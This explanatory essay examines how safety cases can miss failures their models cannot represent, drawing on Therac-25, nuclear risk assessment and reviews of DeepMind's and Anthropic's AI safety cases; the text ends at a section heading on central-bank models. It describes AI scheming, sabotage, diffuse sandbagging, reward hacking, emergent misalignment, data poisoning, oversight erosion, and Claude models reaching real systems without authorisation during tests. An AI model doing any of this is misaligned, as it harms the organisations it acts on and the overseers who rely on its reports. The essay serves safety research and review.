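# How a safety case can detect failures that its own model cannot represent

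## What does it mean for a safety case to be unable to represent a failure?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and later spread to fields including cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) have started to adopt it. A company might write a safety case before releasing a model, to show its board or a regulator why the release is acceptable.

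A safety case usually works through a list of things that could go wrong, ruling out each one with tests, calculations or expert opinion. If a possible failure is missing from the list, and the framework that produced the list cannot represent it, more testing makes everybody more confident without reducing the risk from that failure.

### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system, users and period that the case covers. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments explain why the evidence shows that the system meets the objectives, and the reader should presume the system unsafe until those arguments succeed.

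The worked sketch concerns a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is for the model to have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer argues that the model is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries (an "inability argument"). To support this claim, the developer breaks it down into dangerous capabilities, sets a red line for each, and offers test results to show that the model crosses none of them.

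Even if the tests are excellent, the conclusion follows only if the red lines cover every route to such an event. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who come from the engineering of aircraft and other critical systems, ask safety case writers to state this kind of condition as a separate claim, called a side-claim. For a list of dangers, the side-claim is "nothing else can cause the harm". In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, support for it would have to come from a risk identification report and from consulting experts, which is softer evidence than a test score.

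Reviewers challenge a safety case by writing defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might be false or inadequately supported. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an AI example, from a safety case for a coding agent. One claim in that case is that a misaligned AI (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) would need at least basic situational awareness, roughly a grasp of what it is and where it is running, to cause unacceptable harm. The defeater is that an AI without situational awareness can still cause harm. If the defeater is right, tests of situational awareness provide no evidence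 about that harm.

Defeaters can point outside the list, which makes them one of the more useful tools here, but somebody has to think of them. Bloomfield and Rushby require authors to refute every defeater or accept it as a residual risk, and they consider the work finished only when nobody can conceive of new information that would change the judgment. Whether anyone can depends on the reviewers' imagination as well as on the system. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wants developers to search for countercases (arguments that the system is unsafe) as well as for supporting evidence. It says a search that finds no countercases is informative only if there is reason to trust the searchers.

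The threat model is the list of dangers that a safety case sets out to rule out. It describes the ways harm could come about and the conditions each needs. Feakins and colleagues think the term "threat model" corresponds to what safety engineers call a hazardous event, an event that can cause harm.

### Wrong number, wrong model, or not on the list

Every threat model comes from a framework that can describe only certain possible worlds. The framework's model class is the set of worlds it can describe by changing its parameters while keeping its structure. For example, engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to trace an accident back to combinations of component failures. Raising a pump's failure rate in the tree from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 describes a much worse plant, but that plant is still in the same model class. No choice of rates can describe an accident that has no branch in the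 tree.

A 1961 thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, retold in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026), helps separate the doubts one can have about a model. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet on red involves only what Formenti calls risk, because the gambler knows that the chance of drawing red is one third but doesn't know which ball she will draw. A bet on black also involves ambiguity, because the urn could hold anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls. The gambler doesn't know which of these 61 possible compositions is correct, but she knows that one of them is. Now suppose the urn also contains a green ball that nobody mentioned, so that none of the 61 compositions is correct. Formenti uses the term misspecification for this possibility that the truth lies outside the whole set.

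Nuclear regulators have a similar scheme, closer to daily practice. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, wrote for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission about probabilistic risk assessments, the large event-tree and fault-tree models of how a reactor could come to damage its core. They separate three kinds of uncertainty:

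| Doubt | Example at a nuclear plant | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Which parameter values are right | How often a given component fails | Put a probability distribution on the value and carry it through the calculation |
| Which of the candidate models is right | How the seals of a coolant pump behave once cooling stops | Swap in the alternatives and see whether the decision changes |
| Whether the model includes everything that matters | Accidents during shutdown; the effects of ageing | Bound the contribution if somebody can name it; otherwise no analysis is possible |

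Drouin and colleagues concede that the line between a doubt about parameters and a doubt about models is blurry, since a changed parameter can amount to a slightly changed model. The blur doesn't matter here, because in both cases the right answer is among the candidates and good data will tend to favour it. When the model is incomplete, the right answer is missing, so data can only favour one wrong candidate over another. For contributors that nobody has recognised, the regulators fall back on safety margins, several layers of defence, and monitoring after the decision, none of which depends on naming the failure.

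A model class is misspecified when it does not contain the process that generates the data. Strictly, every model class anyone has used is misspecified, because models simplify. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020) note that formal decision theory has often assumed that the correct model is among those the decision maker posits, and they drop that assumption. They also quote the statistician George Box's remark that "it is inappropriate to be concerned about mice when there are tigers abroad." Box accepted that all models are wrong and wanted scientists to worry about the errors that matter.

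A structural omission is a failure that no member of the model class can describe, so no evidence processed inside the framework can raise its probability. This makes it a much more serious problem than a small error within the model, such as a slightly wrong wear curve for a bearing.

### Missing variables, missing links and missing outcomes

A missing variable is a quantity that is absent from the framework. Suppose an engineer checks whether a balcony will hold by comparing the total weight of the slab, furniture and guests with the strength of new steel brackets. Her calculation doesn't include rust, so weighing the furniture more precisely won't help her predict a collapse caused by rusted brackets. The dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models that many central banks used in 2007 similarly lacked a financial sector.

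When a link is missing, the framework includes all the relevant quantities but assumes away a causal connection between them. Suppose a building has a main pump and a backup, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. The engineer multiplies these rates and calculates that both will fail together 1 time in 10,000. But both pumps draw power through one cable, which fails 1 time in 1,000. The analysis includes the cable as a threat to the lighting but doesn't connect it to the pumps. Both pumps actually fail together about 11 times in 10,000, eleven times the calculated rate. Drouin and colleagues mention a similar omission in nuclear safety, where analysts sometimes leave out fires started by earthquakes for lack of resources.

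A missing outcome is an event that has probability zero in the framework. Suppose a heating engineer models a valve as either open or closed, but real valves can also jam halfway. The model has no state for a jammed valve, so technicians record every test as "open" or "closed". A thousand tests will make the estimate of how often the valve is closed more precise, but the records will never show that it can jam.

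The boundaries are not sharp. The shared cable could also be described as a missing variable in the pump calculation. The label matters little, but the two kinds of omission differ in how hard they are to find. A missing link connects two things already in the model, so a reviewer can look for it by going through every pair (780 for a system of 40 parts) and asking whether one could affect the other. This search will not find a missing variable, because the variable is not in the model.

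Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification, the stage at which engineers check that the system meets its safety requirements. Investigators have traced the failures to the validation of the requirements, which may in turn involve the hazard analysis or the description of the environment. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor feeding the MCAS flight-control software. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), Leveson and Turner similarly observed that most computer-related accidents involved errors in the software requirements, such as omissions and mishandled conditions, and that few involved coding errors.

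This is suggestive, but it doesn't settle how common structural omissions are. The same category includes both hazards that analysts listed but underrated and hazards that their framework could not describe. Aviation also spends so much on verification that the remaining accidents were always likely to have other causes.

### Why evidence cannot lift a probability off zero

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a failure F and a piece of evidence E it reads:

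P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) / P(E)

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a failure F after seeing evidence E as P(F | E) = P(E | F) × P(F) / P(E). If P(F), the probability of the failure before seeing the evidence, is zero, then P(F | E) is also zero, however strongly the evidence points to F.

A very small number behaves quite differently. Start a failure at one in a million, and let evidence arrive that is a thousand times likelier if the failure is real than if it is not. The probability goes to about one in a thousand. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength takes it to about one half. Start at zero and a hundred such pieces leave it at zero. (There is one exception of sorts. If the evidence is impossible under every hypothesis on the list, P(E) is zero as well, the rule gives no answer, and somebody has to rebuild the model. This seldom happens, because most models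 allow for some noise, and with enough noise almost anything is barely possible.)

If the model omits the cause of an accident, it still attributes the accident to the causes it lists, because their probabilities must add up to one however badly each explains what happened. Suppose three listed causes are equally likely at first, and the accident had a chance of one in a thousand under one of them and one in a million under each of the others. Bayes' rule then puts 99.8 percent on the first cause, which looks like a successful diagnosis to someone relying on the model. An unlisted cause might have made the accident nearly certain, but the model assigns it zero probability.

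The Therac-25 fits this pattern closely. It was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), and it gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner describe the fault tree that AECL had drawn up in March 1983. The tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in a hundred billion, but this apparently covered only hardware faults in the computer. The analysts had excluded remaining software errors by assumption, which had the same effect on the total as giving them a probability of zero.

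In July 1985 a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose. AECL could not reproduce the malfunction, suspected a small switch that reported the position of the machine's turntable, and redesigned that part. It then told hospitals that its analysis showed the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. In December a machine with the modification overdosed a patient in Yakima, Washington. Leveson and Turner think a software error probably caused the Hamilton accident as well. There is no record of whether the 1983 fault tree led AECL's engineers to suspect the switch, but one would expect people who had treated the probability of a software error as zero to blame the most plausible hardware fault.

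AECL could have done better without foreseeing the particular bug. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes an analysis of the same machine in which AECL treated any combination of software faults as a single event, without asking how or why they might arise. This is crude, but once software faults are included as an event, analysts can give that event a probability above zero and raise it after accidents.

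### A worked example with three pathways

Suppose a threat model lists three pathways to a serious accident, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000 over the period of use. The developer tests and improves the system until each probability falls to 1 in 10,000. A fourth pathway, which the framework cannot describe, has a probability of 1 in 100, and the work on the other three does not reduce it.

| | Before testing | After testing |
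|---|---|---|
| Three listed pathways together | 0.0030 | 0.0003 |
| Unlisted pathway | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Risk according to the safety case | 0.0030 | 0.0003 |
| True risk | 0.0130 | 0.0103 |
| True risk divided by argued risk | 4.3 | 34 |

(Adding the probabilities ignores the chance of two pathways striking at once, which at this size makes almost no difference.)

Testing cuts the argued risk tenfold, but it cuts the true risk by only about a fifth (0.0027), from about 0.013 to about 0.010. The safety case understates the true risk by a factor of about 4 before the testing and by a factor of 34 after it, so the stated figure becomes less accurate as the evidence improves. If the regulator's limit is 1 in 1,000, the safety case puts the system over the limit before testing and under it afterwards, when the true risk is still ten times the limit.

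In this example, halving the risk from the unlisted pathway would lower the total risk by 0.005, while eliminating all three listed pathways would lower it by only 0.003. Nobody working from the threat model could have seen that effort on the unlisted pathway would help more.

How much the omission matters depends on the probability of the fourth pathway. If that probability is 1 in 100,000, the true risk falls from 0.00301 to 0.00031, which is practically the same as the argued figure. Many omissions must be similarly harmless. But the safety case, including every test result, looks the same in both situations.

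It also matters that the improvements did not affect the unlisted pathway. Some safeguards are broader. An operator who can shut the system down quickly reduces harm even from causes that no one has listed, which is why the nuclear regulators rely on margins and layers of defence against unknown causes. A developer could fairly claim some credit for such safeguards, but would have to justify it with an argument about the safeguard, because tests of the three listed pathways cannot. That argument could also be mistaken, which adds a further probability of being wrong.

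### When a stated limit becomes an omission

Every safety case leaves things out on purpose. Buhl and colleagues want the scope to state the period of validity, the assumptions and the uses that fall outside it, and they consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario for a general-purpose model individually. They also say that their own discussion concentrates on arguments about capabilities, although capabilities are far from the only source of risk. Such limits are not structural omissions, because a safety case's writers can name what they left out and narrow the conclusion to match, and readers who care about the rest know to look elsewhere.

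A stated limit of scope becomes a structural omission when a reader takes a narrow conclusion for a broad one. Suppose a car maker accurately reports that a car stops within 40 metres on a dry road. The maker has not overlooked ice, because the claim covers only dry roads. But if a fleet manager concludes from the report that the brakes are safe and sends the cars into the mountains in January, that decision rests on a model that does not include ice, and more dry-road tests would not add it.

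The Therac-25 is a similar case. Its 1983 fault tree analysis stated that "Any residual software errors are not included in the analysis." In February 1986 AECL wrote to the Yakima clinic that an overdose by the machine was impossible, and in March it told a hospital in Tyler, Texas, the same thing after another overdose there. One operator testified that she had learned of so many safety mechanisms in training that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. Leveson and Turner do not trace these assurances to the fault tree, so the connection is a guess. But the fault tree could support at most a claim about hardware faults, and software checks had replaced many of the traditional hardware interlocks in this machine.

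Authors can cause this misreading by leaving the scope of a safety case unclear. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reviews a published argument that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The argument's top-level claim was very broad, but it was apparently intended to cover only severe harm from misalignment. Six reviewers working part-time for three months could not tell whether it was also meant to cover harm from simple mistakes or from a human misusing a scheming model. A board member with an afternoon to read the case is unlikely to be able to tell either.

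The easiest safeguard is probably to include the limits of the estimate in the sentence that people will quote. In the three-pathway example, it is true that "the risk from these three pathways is 0.0003", but "the risk from this system is 0.0003", which rests on the same evidence, is wrong by a factor of 34.

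## What have published AI safety cases and threat models left out?

In 2025 Google DeepMind published its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic published its first report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. These two documents probably make the field look better than it is, because a company that publishes its reasoning is likely to have thought about it harder than one that doesn't. Outside reviewers have since examined both and still found a good deal missing.

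### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues set out DeepMind's case in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). It is very hard to show that a model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own), so they made an inability argument:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
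2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm, even if it is misaligned.

The conclusion follows from the premises, because if harm requires both abilities, a developer can rule it out by showing that the model lacks either one. Phuong and colleagues ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that the model was almost certainly incapable of severe harm through scheming. But all sixteen tests bear on the second premise, that the model lacks these abilities. If the first premise is false, Gemini's poor results on the tests don't rule out harm.

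*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found much thinner support for the first premise. On stealth, DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. DeepMind labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph containing the analogy with human employees. On situational awareness, DeepMind cited two papers as expert consensus. The reviewers thought these papers showed that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that severe harm is impossible below some minimum level.

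### Severe harm without stealth

The reviewers then looked for cases of severe harm that involved no stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more, citing an estimate with an upper figure of £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a change that nobody had needed to hide reached a privileged system, and the ordinary checks didn't stop it.

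DeepMind's safety case does not define severe harm, so its reviewers defined it as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, so CrowdStrike is the better counterexample.

How far the CrowdStrike example undermines DeepMind's safety case depends on what DeepMind was claiming. The top-level claim in its diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", with no mention of scheming, while the text mostly discusses severe harm via scheming. The reviewers understood the broad wording to be deliberate, on the grounds that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the AI was aligned. On that reading, the claim depends on ordinary oversight being enough, and CrowdStrike is a clear counterexample. If the claim covers only scheming, CrowdStrike is just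 an analogy, though a worrying one, since an AI that wanted to do harm might also need only one bad change. DeepMind could reply that such accidents are extremely rare among the changes software companies make, and that an AI that clumsily tried to cause one would usually get caught. This reasonably supports the claim that severe harm is unlikely, but not the stronger claim that the model could not cause it.

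The framework is missing a link, because the only route it includes from the AI's access to company systems to severe harm depends on stealth.

The reviewers also worked out their own pathways to harm. In one, teams begin by giving an AI low-risk tasks such as documentation and unit tests. It does well, so they give it more autonomy and check it less, until it writes most of the software and few people understand the result. When something goes wrong, nobody is able to notice or step in. This pathway requires no stealth, situational awareness or misalignment, and Barrett and colleagues consider it highly plausible unless a company has robust oversight. They give low to moderate plausibility to a misaligned AI deliberately weakening safety systems, which they think would probably need situational awareness but not much stealth. DeepMind's argument treats oversight as a fixed background condition,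 so it leaves out how heavy use of AI can weaken oversight.

DeepMind tested only the language model, which is one part of a deployed AI agent. The reviewers described such an agent as a system of eleven components, including the model, its instructions, memory, tools, monitors and human overseers. A deployed agent can learn a lot about its surroundings from memory and retrieved documents, so a model that shows low situational awareness in a test may show more in use.

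### Risks that fall between the categories

DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the policy under which it checks models for dangerous capabilities, sorts risks into misuse, machine learning research and development, and misalignment. Barrett and colleagues point out that these categories leave out mistakes, interactions among many AI agents, and combinations such as the misuse of a scheming model. DeepMind researchers had discussed mistakes and multi-agent risks in another paper in 2025, so DeepMind can't have left those two out because it was unaware of them.

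The table below roughly classifies the gaps in the case and the framework around it. The reviewers don't use these labels, and some rows could fit a different one.

| Left out | Kind of omission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from one bad change that nobody hides | Missing link | The only route to severe harm runs through stealth |
| Oversight that weakens as people rely on AI | Missing link | Oversight stays constant however much work the AI does |
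| Misuse of a scheming model | Missing link | The framework has both risks but treats them separately |
| Memory, tools and instructions | Missing variable | The tests cover the language model alone |
| Mistakes | Missing variable | Nothing measures how often the model errs on important tasks |
| Many agents interacting | Missing variable | The argument concerns one model in one deployment |
| Frequent smaller harms | Missing outcome | DeepMind's definition of severe harm, given in another paper, excludes harm that happens regularly |

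Real incidents don't always fit these categories. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. This ordinary human error did damage because the models could break into real systems. Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as resulting from the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies, says Anthropic later backed away from this position, in a list of criticisms reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). If even the developer has trouble deciding whether an incident shows a mistake or misalignment,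 a threat model that handles the two separately will probably miss some of what happens when they combine.

The harm also came from a test. Safety cases normally treat tests as a source of evidence about a system, but a test also gives the system a chance to act. Anthropic first searched for such incidents in about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three. It had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

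Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in response to the disclosures, although it thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (the title refers to another mundane lapse). The Next Web interprets the increase as an allowance for uncertainty, not a response to new evidence. Raising the estimate seems right after an incident that the argument did not account for, even if the argument still looks sound on its own terms.

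### What can be said for DeepMind

Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing its tests and for being unusually explicit about the structure of its argument. Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind also named some defeaters themselves, including several about human oversight. They called these important but expected the case to hold in the near future, and they extended it only to immediate successor models within four months. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind neither estimated the risk that these defeaters leave nor explained why that risk is acceptable.

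It may also be unfair to treat the case as the basis for a release decision. The published summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's properties and tests cites it, which suggests it played some role. But the Frontier Safety Framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory, and the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case or meant it as research. Research can reasonably study one threat and leave the others for later, but if DeepMind relied on the case, something else had to cover the mistakes, the misuse and the combinations. The reviewers saw no document covering these, but they had little contact with the company, and one could exist internally.

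The omission in the first premise is harder to excuse on the grounds that the work is research. The premise is a claim about what severe harm requires, and DeepMind published it less than a year after the CrowdStrike outage.

### Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do autonomously, had much better access to Anthropic, as it saw unredacted reports and could ask staff questions. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report listed nine pathways by which sabotage by Claude Opus 4 might lead to a later catastrophe, including hidden flaws in code, poisoned training data for future models, and distorted decisions inside governments. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that low risk on all nine would mean low sabotage risk overall. This is essentially the side-claim that nothing else can cause the harm.

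METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives the same verdict on completeness for the Claude Opus 4.6 report, which listed eight pathways and no longer included leaks that sabotage the developer. METR's agreement is some evidence that the lists are complete, because its staff know the subject well and were willing to criticise other parts of both reports. But the verdict on completeness takes up one row of a table in each review, while doubts about particular pathways and pieces of evidence fill many pages. It is hard to tell how thoroughly METR searched for missing pathways.

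METR did find gaps inside the listed pathways. In 2025 METR thought Anthropic had focused on whether an AI could sabotage particular experiments and paid too little attention to whether it could steer a safety team towards the wrong research. In 2026 METR noticed that Anthropic no longer stated the earlier report's assumption that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. Without that assumption, Anthropic's low estimate for sabotage inside other developers would have much less support. An early draft also limited the overall assessment to use inside Anthropic. METR objected that this left out a link between outside and inside use, because misalignment that spreads among outside users and might then reach the inside "seems assumed away without being reasoned about". METR withdrew the objection after Anthropic revised the report.

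The most serious finding on coverage is in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026). Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that the risk of catastrophe from automated research in any field was therefore very low. METR replied that full automation is the wrong thing to rule out. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously, with the same dangers. A framework that recognises only "fully automated" and "not fully automated" cannot represent this intermediate case, just as the heating engineer's model, in which a valve is either open or closed, cannot represent a valve that is partly open.

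METR also wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early warning for automation in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic had used AI research as a proxy mainly because it understood that field best. Even for AI research, the evidence was weak, since it came mostly from a survey of 16 employees in which the most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50 percent. Anthropic's argument therefore did not establish that the risk was very low, though that conclusion was probably right. METR agreed with it because of its own tests and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating any dangerous field.

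Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is better on coverage in at least two respects. It includes "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a numbered claim, which reviewers can challenge, and it has a section on considerations outside its scope. It also updates the threshold for automated AI research. A LessWrong commentary on the report defines the threshold as progress twice as fast as before AI assistance, and a partly automated laboratory could meet that.

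Reviewers of the August report have accepted its conclusion but questioned parts of its reasoning. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz summarises METR's view in October as questioning the methodology but affirming that risk is low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk was low but that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. A yes-or-no question about full automation would probably not have revealed the possible crossing.

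### Two findings that older threat models had no place for

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on deployment and containing little about development. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not merely because the planes don't crash in tests. In two 2025 experiments that support their view, training changed models in ways that a natural reading of the training data would not suggest.

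In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. On eight selected open questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained secure code, and also when the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so it seems to depend on the apparent intent behind the examples.

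Before publishing, the team checked whether experts could have predicted this. They gave AI safety researchers a list of possible experimental results with the real ones mixed in and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising. This is much better evidence that the results were hard to predict than the team's own surprise, because most results look obvious once somebody has explained them.

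The finding contradicted the assumption that narrow training has narrow effects. Under that assumption, a developer would check a coding model for bad code but have no reason to test its attitude to humanity. The threat model included both the training data and the general behaviour, but not the link between them. A single clear case is enough to show that the link exists, though the 20 percent figure comes from selected questions and isn't a rate for ordinary use.

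By early 2026 Anthropic's threat model included emergent misalignment, but at first too narrowly. A draft of the Opus 4.6 report named generalisation from reward hacking as the main foreseeable source of dangerous goals. In reward hacking, a model learns to exploit loopholes in its training tasks during reinforcement learning. METR objected that misalignment could plausibly also arise in pretraining or in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate examples. Betley and colleagues had used supervised fine-tuning in the experiment that made emergent misalignment known. METR also removed this objection after Anthropic revised the report.

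In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass traits to a copy of itself through seemingly unrelated data. They instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out everything except numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal over 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. They repeated the experiment with a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. This teacher's student gave misaligned answers to almost 10 percent of open questions, compared with less than 1 percent for students of ordinary teachers.

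The effect mostly failed when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry patterns specific to one model rather than a hidden meaning that any reader could pick up. Cloud and colleagues also analysed an idealised case in which teacher and student start from the same parameters and the teacher then moves a small step away from them. They proved that a small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever those outputs are about.

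This result contradicted the assumption that a developer can keep a trait out of a model by filtering the data for signs of it. That assumption leaves out where the data came from, particularly whether the model that wrote it shares an origin with the model that learns from it. Reading the numbers would not reveal this. The evidence that nobody expected the result is weaker than for emergent misalignment, since it consists mainly of the paper's own description of the result as surprising.

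The experiment bears on one of Anthropic's listed pathways, the poisoning of future models' training data, because it means that a developer may not be able to tell poisoned data from clean data by inspection. The draft report contained a claim that such poisoning "would struggle to compete with ordinary training" on any significant quantity of clean data. METR found no reasoning behind the claim and did not think it was obviously true. Subliminal learning doesn't refute the claim, because the students in the experiment were trained only on the teacher's data, with no clean data to compete with it.

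### Harm that never becomes an event

Most of these threat models define harm as a catastrophe. Critics argue that a framework built this way cannot represent harm that builds up gradually. Barrett and colleagues quote a definition from a DeepMind paper under which harms that happen regularly, such as self-driving car crashes, do not count as severe. Their own definition has the same limitation, since it requires the deaths or losses to come from a single incident. If an AI system contributed to one death in each of 2,000 separate incidents in a year, the total would be twenty times their threshold of 100 deaths, but none of the incidents would count as severe.

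*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader version of the argument. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually replaces people in these roles, human influence could shrink until it cannot be recovered, even if no AI schemes and no single event marks the loss.

The usual defense of these omissions is that they are a choice of scope. METR notes that Anthropic's pilot report does not aim to cover every negative impact of AI, and gives politically biased content as an example of what it leaves out. METR's own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four AI companies, is limited to the risk of rogue deployments, meaning AI agents running outside their developers' control. One document can't cover everything, and there is a decent case for putting sudden catastrophes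 first, because society can often notice and correct a gradual harm but may have no chance to correct a sudden catastrophe.

This reply works for the 2,000 separate deaths, which would show up in accident statistics. It works less well for the drift in oversight that Barrett and colleagues describe, because that drift erodes the ability to notice problems.

Anthropic's choice of scope also involves a factual claim about how loss of control would happen. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it expects loss of control to happen through incidents of sabotage as it defines them. If this is right, ruling out sabotage also rules out loss of control, and leaving out gradual harm matters little. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right, humans could lose control even while the risk on all nine pathways stayed at zero.

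The frameworks leave out gradual processes that don't end in a catastrophe, though they do include some that could. The first pathway on Anthropic's lists, for example, is diffuse sandbagging, in which an AI does safety research slightly worse than it could across a large number of tasks. The sandbagging is spread out over months, but it counts because it could lead to a catastrophe later.

The fix is fairly easy for deaths and financial losses, since a developer can set a limit per year as well as per event. It is harder for human influence, which has no agreed unit. Companies could at least track how much work they have handed over to AI. Calvin's list, as Mowshowitz reproduces it, includes one such figure, which is that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. Somebody would still have to decide how high that share could go before it counted as a harm.

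## Why did central banks' models of 2007 have no financial sector?

Gaps in AI threat models are hard to identify because companies write most of these models in prose. The macroeconomic models that central banks used in 2007 consist of equations, so anyone can check which quantities and connections they lacked. The financial crisis of 2008 showed how much some of those omissions mattered.

### How a DSGE model works

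A DSGE model simulates a small economy of households, firms and a central bank from quarter to quarter as random events disturb it. Economists use such models to forecast and to estimate what a change of policy would do. *On DSGE Models* (Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt, 2018) points out that nobody can run a randomised trial on a whole economy.

The modeller starts with households, which choose how much to work, spend and save so as to be as well off as possible over their whole future. Without its refinements, the resulting rule for spending is:

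c(t) = E[c(t+1)] − (R(t) − E[π(t+1)]) / σ

Here c is consumption, R is the interest rate, π is inflation, E means "the expected value of", and σ measures how reluctant households are to move spending from one quarter to another. If σ is 1 and the interest rate after inflation is one percentage point above normal this quarter, households spend 1 percent less now than they expect to spend next quarter.

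Firms hire workers, rent capital and set prices to maximize profit, but they can't change their prices at any time. Christiano, Eichenbaum and Trabandt estimate that firms change prices about every 2.3 quarters and that wages change about once a year. Because of these delays, the central bank can influence output for a while by moving the interest rate, which it sets by a rule that responds to inflation and output.

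If nothing disturbed this economy, it would settle into a steady state in which output, consumption and investment all grow at the same constant rate. The exact equations describe curves and are hard to solve, so before the crisis modellers generally replaced each curve with a straight line that is accurate near the steady state. In this linear model, a shock twice as large has twice the effect.

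The modeller then adds random shocks, for example to productivity or government spending, which push the economy away from its steady state and fade over time. The last step is to estimate the parameters, usually by giving each one a range of plausible values and narrowing the ranges using decades of quarterly data. Each setting of the parameters describes a different possible economy, and together these economies make up the model class. Through estimation, the modeller can select among these economies but cannot add an equation to the model.

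### What the Smets-Wouters model could not express

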